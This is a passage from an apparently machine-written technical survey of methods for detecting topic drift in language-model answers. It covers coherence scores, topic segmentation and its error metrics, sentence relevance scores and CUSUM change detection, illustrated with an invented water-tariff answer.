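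Time Control can often identify which of two distant sentences came first. For sentences ten apart, it was right about 77% of the time on Wikipedia articles about cities and 89% on conversations about restaurants. For neighbouring sentences, Time Control and all the methods compared with it were close to chance on some kinds of text. Time Control therefore captures a text's broad progress better than its sentence-to-sentence links, while the entity grid does roughly the opposite.

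Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BBScore*, used the bridge to score existing texts. They estimate an extra factor, $\sigma_m^2$, from training documents to set how much wandering is normal for that kind of text. For a text of $n$ sentences at points $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the score is

$$B = \frac{1}{n-2}\left|\sum_{i=2}^{n-1}\left(\ln(2\pi\sigma_i^2) + \frac{\lVert s_i-\mu_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)\right|$$

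where $\mu_i$ is the bridge's mean at sentence $i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ is its variance multiplied by $\sigma_m^2$. A lower score is meant to indicate a more coherent text.

They tested it on Wikipedia articles about cities. In some tests they shuffled the whole article, and in others they shuffled only a few three-sentence windows. The table gives the percentage of original and shuffled pairs in which each method rated the original as more coherent. Moon and colleagues published the neural model in 2019, and the last column shows results with the addition of a small classifier trained on shuffled examples.

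| What was shuffled | Entity grid | Neural model | BBScore | BBScore with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 85.7 | 99.7 | 83.4 | 98.9 |
| Blocks of ten sentences | 64.7 | 96.1 | 78.7 | 98.5 |
| One window of three | 53.0 | 77.5 | 50.3 | 55.2 |
| Three windows of three | 66.7 | 87.9 | 64.1 | 75.7 |

BBScore loses less accuracy than the entity grid when whole blocks move, but does no better than guessing when a single window changes. This seems promising for measuring drift, but the city articles all run from a summary through history and geography to population, so the method may partly have learned what comes where in such an article. An answer about water tariffs has no standard order. Sheng and colleagues note that they used only one dataset and that the score still needs comparison with human ratings.

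The greater problem for drift is that BBScore takes both ends of the path from the text itself. Suppose one number described the subject of each sentence in the tariff answer, with 0 for tariffs and 1 for climate diplomacy. The positions below are invented, and the last two columns give the bridge's mean for two possible endings:

| Sentence | Position | Mean if the path ends at 1 | Mean if the path ends at 0 |
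|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0 |

Because the answer ends on climate diplomacy, BBScore would use the column that ends at 1. Sentence 10 is then only 0.08 from its expected position on the bridge, and sentence 7, which is on task, is the furthest from its own. If the path ended at 0 instead, sentence 7 would be exactly at its expected position and sentence 10 would be 0.9 away.

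Sheng and colleagues say that a coherent text should emphasise its main idea near both the beginning and the end. Their score relies on the ending doing this but doesn't test whether it does, so a text that drifts steadily to a new subject can be scored as a normal progression from beginning to end.

There is also little evidence that following a bridge prevents generated text from drifting. Wang, Durmus and colleagues later found that their original code had not used the planned path when generating text. In the corrected experiments, repeating the starting point often worked as well as the bridge or better. When they forced models to continue restaurant conversations past their natural end, using the largest version of each method, section lengths were off by 33% with the bridge and 9% with the repeated starting point.

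### Agreement with human readers

Human ratings are a harder test than shuffled text. Liu and Strube (2025), in *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment*, combined shared entities with discourse relations, such as one sentence giving the cause of another. They tested this on emails, forum posts and business reviews that experts had rated as low, medium or high in coherence. Their best model matched the experts' rating 63.2% of the time, compared with 60.1% for a version that used only the text. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 97.8% on shuffled articles, because three-way ratings are harder to match than a choice between two texts, but they suggest that near-perfect scores on shuffled text don't carry over to ordinary writing.

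Language models can also rate coherence from a prompt. Without extra training, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the experts only 40.9% of the time, or 46.9% when the prompt listed the entity links and discourse relations. Fine-tuning on rated examples raised agreement to 61.3% when the prompt included this information. Llama 3.1 8B is small by current standards, and Liu and Strube mention earlier work in which GPT-4's ratings were comparable to those of human annotators.

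One of Llama's mistakes resembles a failure to notice drift. A rambling supermarket review moved from grumpy staff to trolley storage to the price of vegetables. The experts rated its coherence as low, but Llama rated it high and described the points as clear and easy to follow. When the prompt included the entity links, Llama changed its rating to low.

Human readers can also mistake a badly connected text for a coherent one when something earlier happens to match what comes next. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied these coherence illusions using Dutch texts with words such as "again" and "too", which need a connection to earlier text. Language models assigned lower probability to incoherent continuations than to coherent ones, but the difference was smaller when the earlier text contained a matching distractor. The echo of the opening in sentence 12 of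 the tariff answer might have a similar effect, though the experiments didn't cover this kind of match.

### Adding the prompt as a reference point

A coherence score that uses only the answer can't distinguish drift from a good essay on a changing subject. The same twelve sentences might be a reasonable reply to "Explain how local water prices connect to international climate policy".

A coherence score can miss topic drift even when the scorer is given the prompt. *GUARD* (2025) scores coherence as the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, given the prompt and everything written so far. Once the answer has drifted, text that stays on the new topic counts as a good fit. The human ratings of fit that He and colleagues collected have the same weakness. Prompt-relevance scores avoid it by comparing each sentence directly with the prompt.

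A judge's instructions can also fail to cover drift. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) has a judge rate an answer's coherence "in relation to the question", ignoring its truth and helpfulness. But the rubric defines coherence as readable language, connected ideas and a consistent train of thought, and lists contradictions, disconnected sentences and incoherent repetition as faults. A judge that followed it could give the tariff answer a high mark. The rubric suits a study of whether an intervention has garbled a model's language, but a high mark isn't evidence that an answer stayed on task.

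*Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that talk with a user, uses a judge to check whether each of the agent's turns follows from the previous messages, and whether the turns together steer the conversation towards solving the user's task. An agent scores 3 for meeting both criteria, 2 for meeting one and 1 for meeting neither. An agent that responds coherently but drifts away from the task can therefore get the same score as one that stays on task through a disjointed conversation. Reporting the two results separately would be better for detecting drift.

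The judge agreed moderately with human ratings, with a weighted kappa of 0.51 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It did better at comparing systems, choosing the same system as people in 84.3% of 51 pairs where people rated one system's coherence significantly higher.

A Brownian bridge could also use the prompt, by fixing the end of the path near it instead of at the answer's last sentence. In the invented example, this would make sentence 10 the clear outlier. But it might penalise good final sentences, which don't have to resemble the prompt.

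Any such score would need human labels for individual sentences, which most coherence ratings don't provide. *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026), for example, tracks coherence through each of 250 machine-written texts, but its human ratings apply to whole texts. Researchers can use such ratings to test whether a coherence curve predicts overall quality, but not whether a dip at, say, sentence 8 marks where drift begins.

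## Topic segmentation: finding where the subject changes

Topic segmentation divides a text where its subject changes. It gives the positions of those changes, which coherence ratings usually don't. Test data are easy to find because section headings mark many of these points. A segmenter meant to find drift should place a boundary between sentences 7 and 8 of the tariff answer.

### TextTiling

Hearst (1997), in *TextTiling*, assumes that each subtopic has its own vocabulary, so that many of the words change when the subtopic does. With its default settings, the method works like this:

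1. Ignore common words such as "the", and reduce the others to their roots.
2. Cut the text into strips of 20 words. At every gap between strips, take the ten strips before it as one block and the ten after it as another.
3. Score the gap by the similarity of the two blocks, and plot the scores in order.
4. Smooth the plot by averaging each score with its two neighbours.
5. From each gap, climb to the nearest peak on either side. The two climbs added together are the gap's depth.
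6. Place boundaries at the deepest valleys, and move each one to the nearest paragraph break.

The similarity in step 3 is the cosine of the two blocks' word counts,

$$\frac{\sum_t w_{t,1}\,w_{t,2}}{\sqrt{\sum_t w_{t,1}^2\;\sum_t w_{t,2}^2}}$$

where $w_{t,1}$ and $w_{t,2}$ are the number of times word $t$ occurs in each block.

The tariff answer has about 270 words, and two default blocks cover 400. This example therefore uses sentences in place of strips, with invented similarities for the 11 gaps:

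| Gap after sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | .70 | .68 | .71 | .69 | .70 | .67 | .64 | .66 | .62 | .68 | .70 |

Without smoothing, the plot has four valleys. The deepest is after sentence 9, where the similarity is 0.62. The nearest peaks are 0.66 on the left and 0.70 on the right, so the depth is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. The valley after sentence 7 has a depth of 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08, and the other two have depths of 0.05 and 0.03. The strongest boundary therefore falls between sentences 9 and 10, although the text began to drift away from tariffs at sentence 8.

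Whether the valley after sentence 7 also becomes a boundary depends on the depth cutoff, the minimum spacing and any smoothing. One of Hearst's cutoffs keeps valleys deeper than the mean depth minus half a standard deviation. For these four valleys the cutoff is about 0.053, so both deep valleys pass. But Hearst also requires at least three strips between boundaries, and only two sentences separate these. If the deeper valley takes priority, the boundary at the drift onset is dropped and the later one stays. Smoothing would instead merge the two valleys into one, with its lowest point after sentence 8.

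Hearst tested the method on 12 magazine articles, most of them 1,800 to 2,500 words long, in which seven readers had marked the topic changes. It was less accurate than the readers on almost every article. In another test, Hearst joined 44 newspaper articles end to end and had the program place 43 boundaries, one for each join. Twenty-nine of them fell within three sentences of a real join. Some of the strongest wrong boundaries marked real changes of subtopic within an article.

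### Measuring a segmenter's errors

Exact matching is too strict for segmentation because it penalizes a boundary one sentence late as much as one ten sentences late. The two usual measures, $P_k$ and WindowDiff, give partial credit for near misses. $P_k$ is a simpler version of a measure that *Text Segmentation Using Exponential Models* introduced in 1997.

$P_k$ is the proportion of sentence pairs for which the program's segmentation and the true one disagree about whether the two sentences share a segment. It is calculated over every pair of sentences that are $k$ apart, where $k$ is half the average length of a true segment. A perfect segmentation scores 0, and one with no boundaries scores about 0.5 on typical test sets.

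Pevzner and Hearst (2002), in *A Critique and Improvement of an Evaluation Metric for Text Segmentation*, proposed WindowDiff, which compares the number of boundaries between the two sentences:

$$\text{WindowDiff} = \frac{1}{N-k}\sum_{i=1}^{N-k} \mathbf{1}\big[\,b_{\text{true}}(i,i+k) \neq b_{\text{pred}}(i,i+k)\,\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of sentences, $b(i,i+k)$ is the number of boundaries between sentences $i$ and $i+k$, and the bracket equals 1 if the two boundary counts differ and 0 otherwise.

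Suppose the tariff answer has one true boundary, after sentence 7. The segments have seven and five sentences, so $k$ is 3 and there are nine pairs. The first pair is sentences 1 and 4, and the last is sentences 9 and 12.

| Predicted boundaries | $P_k$ | WindowDiff |
|---|---|---|
| After sentence 7 | 0 | 0 |
| After sentence 8 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| After sentence 9 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| After sentences 7 and 9 | 2/9 | 3/9 |
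| None | 3/9 | 3/9 |

In the fourth row, $P_k$ misses an error that WindowDiff catches. Sentences 7 and 10 are in different segments in both versions, so $P_k$ counts the pair as correct even though the program placed two boundaries between them instead of one.

By both measures, a detector that finds no boundary does better than one that finds the right boundary two sentences late. A near miss by $e$ sentences can add $2e$ errors, while a missed boundary adds at most $k$. Someone looking for drift would much prefer a late warning to none, so neither measure is a good way to choose a drift detector.

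$P_k$ also penalizes missed boundaries more than false ones. In Pevzner and Hearst's simulations, $P_k$ was 0.245 when a program missed half of the true boundaries and 0.128 when it added a false boundary to half of the segments. WindowDiff was about 0.24 in both cases. But Fournier (2013), in *Evaluating Text Segmentation using Boundary Edit Distance*, argues that both measures favour segmentations with few or tightly clustered boundaries. Fournier's alternative, boundary similarity, pairs predicted boundaries with true ones. It gives 1 for an exact match, part of a point for a near miss and 0 for an unmatched boundary, then averages these scores.

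### From word counts to language models

C99, which Choi introduced in *Advances in domain independent linear text segmentation* (2000), compares every sentence with every other sentence, not just neighbouring blocks. Choi considered raw similarities between short passages unreliable because one extra shared word can change them greatly, so C99 replaces each similarity with its rank among nearby values. It then splits the text repeatedly, each time at the point that makes the sentences within each segment most similar to one another, and stops when another split would improve this only slightly.

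Choi tested C99 on 700 artificial documents, each made by joining the openings of ten unrelated texts. C99's error rate was 10% to 18%, compared with 43% to 48% for TextTiling and 46% or 47% for placing no boundaries. The test put TextTiling at a disadvantage because the passages had only 3 to 11 sentences, so a block of TextTiling's default size could span several passages.

Bayesian segmentation treats the text as randomly generated, with each topic having its own word probabilities. The program looks for the division into segments that best explains the words. In the tariff answer, one topic might make "charge" and "city" likely, and another "emissions" and "countries". A boundary is worth adding if two sets of word probabilities explain the text much better than one.

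Supervised segmenters learn from labeled examples. For *Text Segmentation as a Supervised Learning Task*, Koshorek, Cohen and colleagues (2018) collected 727,746 Wikipedia articles and used the tables of contents as labels. Their neural network turns each sentence into a vector, then processes the vectors in order to estimate the probability that each sentence ends a segment. On 50 test articles, its $P_k$ was 18.2%, close to the human annotators' 15.0%. Koshorek and colleagues suggest that the annotators were at a disadvantage because they had seen too few articles to learn how finely Wikipedia divides its subjects.

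They also found that a method that works on artificial documents may not work on real ones. GraphSeg, an older method that links similar sentences, had an error of 5.6% to 7.2% on Choi's joined passages. On the Wikipedia articles its error was 63.6%, worse than the 52.7% from placing boundaries at random. The wording differs far more between two unrelated texts than between two sections of one article.

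The same gap appears with modern sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning rather than word counts. Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Unsupervised Text Segmentation via Kernel Change-Point Detection on Sentence Embeddings*, divide a text so that the vectors within each segment are close together, and add a fixed penalty for every boundary. They call the method Embed-KCPD. These are some of their $P_k$ scores, in per cent:

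| Method | Choi's joined passages | Joined research abstracts | Wiki-300 | Wiki-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTiling with word counts | 46 | 47.9 | 60.3 | 47.6 |
| TextTiling with embeddings (MPNet) | 31.7 | 27.1 | 38.1 | 38.9 |
| Embed-KCPD (RoBERTa) | 5.0 | 8.3 | 32.4 | 39.5 |

The last two columns show results on Wikipedia articles. Embed-KCPD is far ahead on joined texts, but on Wiki-50 it is no better than TextTiling with embeddings.

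Language models can segment a text directly. *Topic Segmentation Using Generative Language Models* (Mackenzie, Shah and Frenett, 2026) tests this with a prompt that numbers the gaps between sentences, and GPT-3.5 replies with the numbers of the boundaries. On ten articles that the experimenters segmented by hand, GPT-3.5 had a boundary similarity of 0.38, compared with 0.20 for the better of two embedding methods. On joined Wikipedia sections, the best embedding method did better, scoring 0.46 to GPT-3.5's 0.29. The queries date from August 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. But the results suggest that embeddings are better at detecting abrupt changes of subject, while language models are better at detecting the subtler changes within a real article.

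Newer models still miss many boundaries. In *Zero-Shot Cue-Grounded Topic Segmentation of Spoken Documents*, Choi, Jeon and Kang (2026) tested several methods on 1,800 transcripts from six collections of meetings and videos, using six language models that included GPT-5.6 Terra. Their method asks the model to quote phrases that open a new topic and places boundaries there. If there are too few clear phrases, it asks the model to segment by meaning instead. The table gives averages over the six collections and, for the two prompting methods, also over the six models.

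| Method | $P_k$ | WindowDiff | True boundaries found, per 100 | False boundaries, per 100 true ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTiling | 0.620 | 0.910 | 61.6 | 1,361.8 |
| SegmentLLM (groups sentences by topic) | 0.307 | 0.379 | 54.6 | 148.3 |
| Quoted opening phrases | 0.208 | 0.257 | 55.5 | 58.2 |

The method that scored best on both error measures missed 44.5% of true boundaries. TextTiling found more of them, but only by placing boundaries almost everywhere. The newer method's advantage over SegmentLLM came mostly from placing fewer false boundaries.

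### How finely to divide

Topic segmentation is difficult partly because a text has no single correct number of topics. In the collections that Choi and colleagues used, a typical segment ranged from 12.9 sentences in YouTube videos to 241 in research meetings. Coen (2025), in *When F1 Fails*, examined this problem in eight dialogue collections. Changing a single model's boundary threshold altered the scores more than switching to a different method did. Even methods that ignored meaning scored competitively when they drew about as many boundaries as the annotators did.

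A segmenter's published score may therefore depend largely on how well its threshold suits the test collection. A threshold tuned on Wikipedia sections could split a good tariff answer into separate segments on costs, charges and fairness, while one tuned on research meetings would probably not split the drifting answer at all.

### A boundary is only a candidate for drift

Hearst built TextTiling to find changes of subtopic, which a good report makes on purpose. Her main example is a 21-paragraph magazine article about life on Earth and other planets. It moves from the search for life in space to the moon's chemistry, then to the moon's role in evolution and on to binary stars. All these subtopics serve the article's main topic. Hearst assumes that at least one main topic runs the length of the text, an assumption that fails when an answer drifts.

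Even a good ending can produce a boundary. TextTiling marked one before the article's last paragraph, a summary, because the vocabulary changed. If the tariff answer had ended with a conclusion about tariffs after a paragraph on droughts, the return to tariffs might have looked much like a change of subject.

Each segment must therefore be compared with the prompt, or with the outline if there is one. Suppose TextTiling splits the tariff answer after sentence 9. Sentences 10 to 12 contain no advice on setting a tariff, so that segment fails the check. The first segment probably passes, because seven of its nine sentences are on task. The check then detects the drift but places its onset too late, at sentence 10. Finding the true onset requires working back from the boundary one sentence at a time. If each sentence already has a relevance score, the segmenter may add little.

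Misplaced boundaries also affect any later scoring of the segments. In *Rethinking Meeting Effectiveness* (2026), language models rated how effective each part of a meeting was. The models were much better than older methods at finding the parts, but their ratings agreed substantially less with the reference ratings when they used their own boundaries instead of the true ones. A reward that scores an answer segment by segment could have the same problem.

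### When drift leaves no boundary

Hearst noticed that a vocabulary that changes very gradually produces a long, flat valley, which fits the method's assumptions poorly. Placing a boundary at each end is usually reasonable when the valley is long, but the choice is somewhat arbitrary when it is short. In the extreme case, the text from the last section in which every sentence vector turns by the same angle, the similarity is equal at every gap. Every depth is therefore zero, and there is no valley where TextTiling can place a boundary.

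Methods that compare whole segments can do a little better on text that drifts gradually. Embed-KCPD might still divide such a text, because the first and last sentences differ so much. But the theory behind the method assumes that each segment keeps the same character throughout and then changes at a definite point. Gradual drift has no such point, so the boundary's position would depend more on the penalty and the length of the text than on where the answer stopped being useful.

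Other segmenters depend on signs that smooth drift lacks. *SegNSP* (2026) estimates the probability of a boundary from each pair of consecutive sentences, and in the tariff answer every pair fits together. The method based on quoted phrases needs an opening such as "Next, let's discuss staffing", but sentence 8 begins by repeating "reservoirs" from sentence 7, which makes it sound like a continuation. A language model that segments by meaning might still detect the change, but these results don't show how often it would.

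Few tests of topic segmentation use machine-written text, and those few don't study drift. Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez had GPT-4.1 write 500 sentences on each of five subjects, including coffee and dogs, and joined pieces of the resulting text at random points. Their method became more accurate as the joined texts grew longer. However, they gave GPT-4.1 the subject again before every sentence, which would discourage drift, and the subject changed only where they had joined two pieces, so every change was abrupt.

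*Beyond checkmate* (2025) reports that AI texts are easier to segment than human ones, but its segments are the introduction, body and conclusion. An essay can have all three and still have a conclusion about the wrong subject. *Segmenting Human-LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection* (2026) looks for where the author changes from a person to a model, whatever the subject. None of these tests contains an answer that one model wrote in one go and that drifted gradually from its prompt, so a segmenter's accuracy on such text is unknown.

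## Scoring drift sentence by sentence

Topic segmentation compares the parts of an answer with one another, so each segment still needs checking against the prompt. A sentence-level detector compares the answer with the prompt from the start. It works in five steps:

1. Split the answer into sentences.
2. Give each sentence a relevance score, a number for how closely it relates to the prompt.
3. Smooth the scores, so that one odd sentence has little effect.
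4. Test whether the scores have fallen and stayed low.
5. If they have, report the drift onset.

The relevance score matters most, because the later steps can't find a change that the scores don't register.

### Embedding similarity and judges

Embedding similarity is probably the relevance score that takes the least compute. It is the cosine similarity between the embedding vectors of the prompt and the sentence. Scoring the tariff answer takes only thirteen short runs of a small model, one for the prompt and one for each of the twelve sentences.

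The weakness of this method is that it scores each sentence without context. In sentence 7, "it" should keep the power to add a surcharge, but only sentence 6 shows that "it" is a city. Sentence 8, on why reservoirs run low, is where the drift starts, yet it mentions water and might well score higher than sentence 7 against a question about water tariffs. Embedding each sentence together with the one before it would clarify the pronoun, but sentence 8 would then get some of its score from sentence 7.

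Similarity also measures whether text shares a subject, not whether it is useful. *GIER* (2025) uses a related measure for sentences that a model has picked out of a privacy policy to answer a question. A classifier assigns each sentence a type from an ordered list, and the drift score is the average distance between the sentences' types and the question's type. If the question is of type 4 and the sentences are of types 4, 3 and 6, the score is (0 + 1 + 2)/3, or 1. The paper notes that sentences of other types often help the reader. An answer about how long a company keeps data may reasonably begin with what data it collects, although that counts as drift.

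A judge can take usefulness into account. The developer gives it the prompt, the answer and one sentence, and asks whether the sentence answers the question, supplies background that the answer needs, or does neither. This score takes the most compute. If the judge processes the whole answer again for every sentence, doubling the answer's length roughly quadruples the compute. Asking for all the labels in one call takes much less, but the judge has to keep track of a long list.

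In *Stay Focused* (2025), several models debate a problem over a number of turns, and a judge compares the solutions from two consecutive turns to decide whether the debate has drifted. This should work for a sudden change, but to catch gradual drift the judge should compare each sentence with the question.

### The gain from seeing the prompt

A language model's own probabilities give another relevance score. If a sentence responds to the prompt, the prompt should make it more likely than the preceding text alone does. For sentence $s_i$ with $n_i$ tokens and prompt $x$, the log-probability gain is

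$$g_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\Big[\log P(s_i \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}) - \log P(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})\Big]$$

Suppose sentence 4 has 25 tokens and a log-probability of −50 with the prompt and −55 without it. Its gain is 5/25, or 0.2 per token. If sentence 11 has the same log-probability either way, its gain is zero, which suggests that the sentence is unrelated to the question about tariffs.

The quantity is a form of pointwise mutual information, which measures how much one piece of text reveals about another. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) ranks possible diagnoses in a similar way, by subtracting each diagnosis's score without the patient's report from its score with the report. This keeps common diagnoses from ranking high just because they are common, and in a drift detector it should keep stock phrases from scoring well just because they are easy to predict.

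A developer can score every sentence by running a language model over the answer twice, once with the prompt and once without. This requires token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. *PromptNCE* (2026) tries to estimate pointwise mutual information by prompting alone, which would avoid this requirement.

A bigger problem is that the gain shrinks as the answer grows, even if the answer stays on task. After six good sentences about tariffs, the question is easy to infer from the text, so seeing it adds little.

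Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, measured a similar effect in poems about animals. They had Llama 3.1 8B write the first 100 tokens of each poem, then compared each token's probability under the original request with its probability under a prompt that asked for a rating of the poem. On their fitted curve, the average difference falls from about 0.041 at token 10 to 0.020 at token 100. But in two of the five models they tested, changing the task still made a clearly larger difference than rewording the request, and the two curves didn't converge.

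*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) found the same tendency inside the models. Xiang put the same human-written text after two different prompts and compared the hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each token. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the distance from the prompt and $\alpha$ was between about 0.55 and 0.7. At ten times the distance, about 20% to 28% of the difference remains.

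A low gain at sentence 30 is therefore not evidence of drift by itself. The developer should compare it with the gains of on-task sentences at about the same position in other answers. This adjusts for the gain expected at that position, but it can't restore the gap between on-task and off-task sentences. If an on-task sentence typically gains 0.01 at that point and an off-task one gains nothing, ordinary variation between sentences could hide the difference.

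Dropping the preceding text from both terms would avoid the shrinkage. The score would then compare the sentence's probability after the prompt alone with its probability after no text. But the problem with "it" in sentence 7 would return.

### How word overlap rewards repetition

A measure that ignores the prompt can fail badly, as an example from January 2026 shows. The word-overlap score in *Projected Autoregression* compares the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the first and last thirds of a text, and less overlap counts as more drift. These are the results for ordinary token-by-token generation:

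| Decoding rule | Drift score | Repetition score |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.454 | 0.480 |
| Nucleus sampling (top 0.95) | 0.906 | 0.006 |
| Greedy with a repetition penalty | 0.966 | 0.000 |

Greedy decoding was the only method in the paper without a high drift score, and it scored far lower than the others. The paper attributes this to repetition, since the texts kept repeating themselves and the last third reused the words of the first. With the repetition penalty, greedy decoding went from the lowest drift score to the highest.

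In the paper's separate tests on GPT-2, a prompt described fog rolling into a harbour, and greedy decoding responded with "I'm sorry" over and over. The text left its subject immediately, but its drift score would be zero because its first and last thirds contain the same words. A developer who trained a model to minimise this score could end up rewarding repetition. A relevance score that compares each sentence with the prompt should rate every "I'm sorry" as irrelevant.

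### Testing for a lasting change

Suppose one of the better scores gives these values for the twelve sentences about water tariffs: .82, .79, .80, .77, .81, .76, .78, .66, .61, .43, .38 and .35. The fall is obvious when all the values are available, but a program needs a rule for when a fall is large and lasting enough to count as drift.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard rule of this kind. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and it became a common method of quality control. It adds up how far the scores fall short of what the developer expects:

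$$C_i = \max\big(0,\; C_{i-1} + (\mu - k) - r_i\big)$$

Here $r_i$ is the relevance score of sentence $i$, $\mu$ is the expected level, and $k$ is the slack, a shortfall small enough to ignore. The sum starts at zero and can't go below it, so a very relevant opening can't offset later drift. The detector raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold $h$.

Let the expected level be 0.78, the slack 0.05 and the threshold 0.4. Only a score below 0.73 can then raise the sum. The first seven sentences all score higher than that, so the sum is still zero after sentence 7:

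| Sentence | Relevance | 0.73 minus relevance | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.78 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 11 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 1.22 |

The alarm comes at sentence 10, but the usual rule, which *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) also describes, dates the change from the sum's last reset before the alarm. The sum was last zero at sentence 7, so the estimated drift onset is sentence 8. In the same example, TextTiling put its strongest boundary two sentences later, between sentences 9 and 10.

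The running sum already does most of the smoothing. Averaging each sentence's score with the previous two would delay the alarm to sentence 11 and move the estimated onset to sentence 9. Including the next sentence's score in the average avoids this shift, but then the detector can't score a sentence until the next one is available.

The sum doesn't guarantee that a change is lasting. With these settings, a single sentence that scored 0.33 or less would set off the alarm. Limiting each sentence's contribution to 0.30 would prevent this, because the alarm would then need contributions from at least two sentences. The alarm in the example would still come at sentence 10.

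The slack determines how gradual a drift the detector can catch. A common choice puts the reference value, here 0.73, halfway between the average score before the change and the average expected after it, so a slack of 0.05 suits a fall of 0.10. If the developer expected relevance to fall from 0.78 to 0.40, the reference value would be 0.59. Sentences 8 and 9 would then count as normal, the alarm would come at sentence 12, and the estimated onset would be sentence 10. A small slack is better for drift in small steps, but it makes the detector more sensitive to ordinary variation.

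### False alarms and delay

A lower threshold gives an earlier alarm but also flags more digressions that turn out to be useful. The last column of the table below is for the version of the answer in which sentence 10 returns to tariffs and says the surcharge should start automatically. If that sentence scores 0.80, the running sum falls from 0.19 to 0.12.

| Threshold | Alarm in the drifting answer | Alarm in the answer that returns to tariffs |
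|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Sentence 8 | Sentence 8 (false) |
| 0.15 | Sentence 9 | Sentence 9 (false) |
| 0.4 | Sentence 10 | None |
| 0.8 | Sentence 11 | None |
| 1.2 | Sentence 12 | None |

The two versions are the same up to sentence 9, so no threshold on these scores could flag the drifting answer by then without also flagging the other one.

Under ideal conditions, the trade-off has a simple form. Suppose each step adds the logarithm of how much more likely the new score is after a change than before it. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when a model can stop reasoning, notes that a threshold of $\ln \gamma$ then gives at least $\gamma$ observations, on average, before a false alarm. When false alarms are rare, the average delay can't be much shorter than

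$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence of the scores after the change from the scores before it. If $D$ is 2 per sentence, allowing one false alarm per 100 sentences means a delay of about 2.3 sentences, and allowing one per 1,000 means about 3.5. If $D$ is only 0.5, the delays are about 9 and 14 sentences, and the tariff answer would be over before the alarm.

The relevance scores in the example aren't logarithms of this kind, so the formula can't be used to set their threshold. A developer would instead have to run the detector on text known to be on task and count the false alarms.

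Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, tested CUSUM inside single answers, though the aim was to catch false or unsupported statements instead of changes of subject. The detectors used 33 measurements per token, and the test set had 2,700 model answers, 943 of them with passages that annotators had marked as hallucinated. These are the results for a recurrent network combined with CUSUM:

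| Average tokens before a false alarm | Delay when it caught the onset | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.0 tokens | 19% |
| 100 | 11.5 tokens | 24% |
| 200 | 13.3 tokens | 32% |

The delay grows as false alarms become rarer, as the theory predicts. But the detector missed most onsets, and the delays leave those out. Counting each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the answer raises the average at the middle setting to between 56 and 66 tokens.

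At the same setting, the simplest detector took 30.8 tokens to react, and the network took 11.5. Better scores for each token accounted for about two thirds of that improvement, and the running sum for about a quarter. If the same is true of topic drift, developers should put most of their effort into the relevance score and less into the change test.

Drift may be easier to catch than hallucinations in one respect, because a lasting departure from the topic provides more evidence with every sentence. The hallucinated passages averaged about 11 tokens, so the detectors had little time before the text became accurate again. But gradual drift starts with sentences that look nearly normal, such as sentence 8.

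### What human labels can test

A drift detector needs testing on answers in which people have marked the drift. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) introduced an early source of such labels, SCARECROW, in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* They gave models the first sentence of a news article and had them write a paragraph to follow it. Ten people then marked the faults in each paragraph and assigned each one to one of ten categories.

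One category, "off-prompt", is close to topic drift. In one example, the prompt is "Dogs are the new kids", and a sentence about how rarely people visit the dentist interrupts a paragraph about dog owners. The limit on each sentence's contribution would let this one-sentence departure pass. The category also includes contradictions. If the prompt reports record growth in China and the continuation says that the economy shrank, the text counts as off-prompt but is still on topic.

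One annotator's off-prompt marks had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.31 against the combined marks of the other nine, so they were usually right but covered less than a third of what the others found. If each annotator independently had a 31% chance of noticing a fault, five together would catch about 84% of faults. A detector may therefore be right when it flags a sentence that one annotator ignored. A classifier that Dou and colleagues trained on the annotators' labels reached a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.29.

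SCARECROW's models are long out of date, and its paragraphs have at most 145 tokens, which is too short for much drift. Newer datasets cover stronger models or have clearer labels, but none fits the problem exactly.

In *MEMERAG*, Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues (2025) had people label 2,322 sentences from model answers in five languages as directly answering the question, adding context or unrelated. In English, 65.2% of the sentences answered the question, 32.5% added context and 2.2% were unrelated. A detector that treated context as drift would therefore mislabel about a third of these English sentences.

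Annotators agreed closely on relevance (0.93 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this check used only ten questions per language. Explicit labels improved agreement, which was lower in an earlier version that asked whether a sentence was a must-have, nice to have or irrelevant.

The proportion of unrelated sentences was higher in German, at 12.2%, but "unrelated" does not necessarily mean drift. One German sentence labeled unrelated was "Here are some examples:". The answers are also too short to show a lasting change. They average 24 to 52 words, depending on the language. Cruz Blandón and colleagues tested judges on whether sentences were faithful to their sources and left relevance for others to test.

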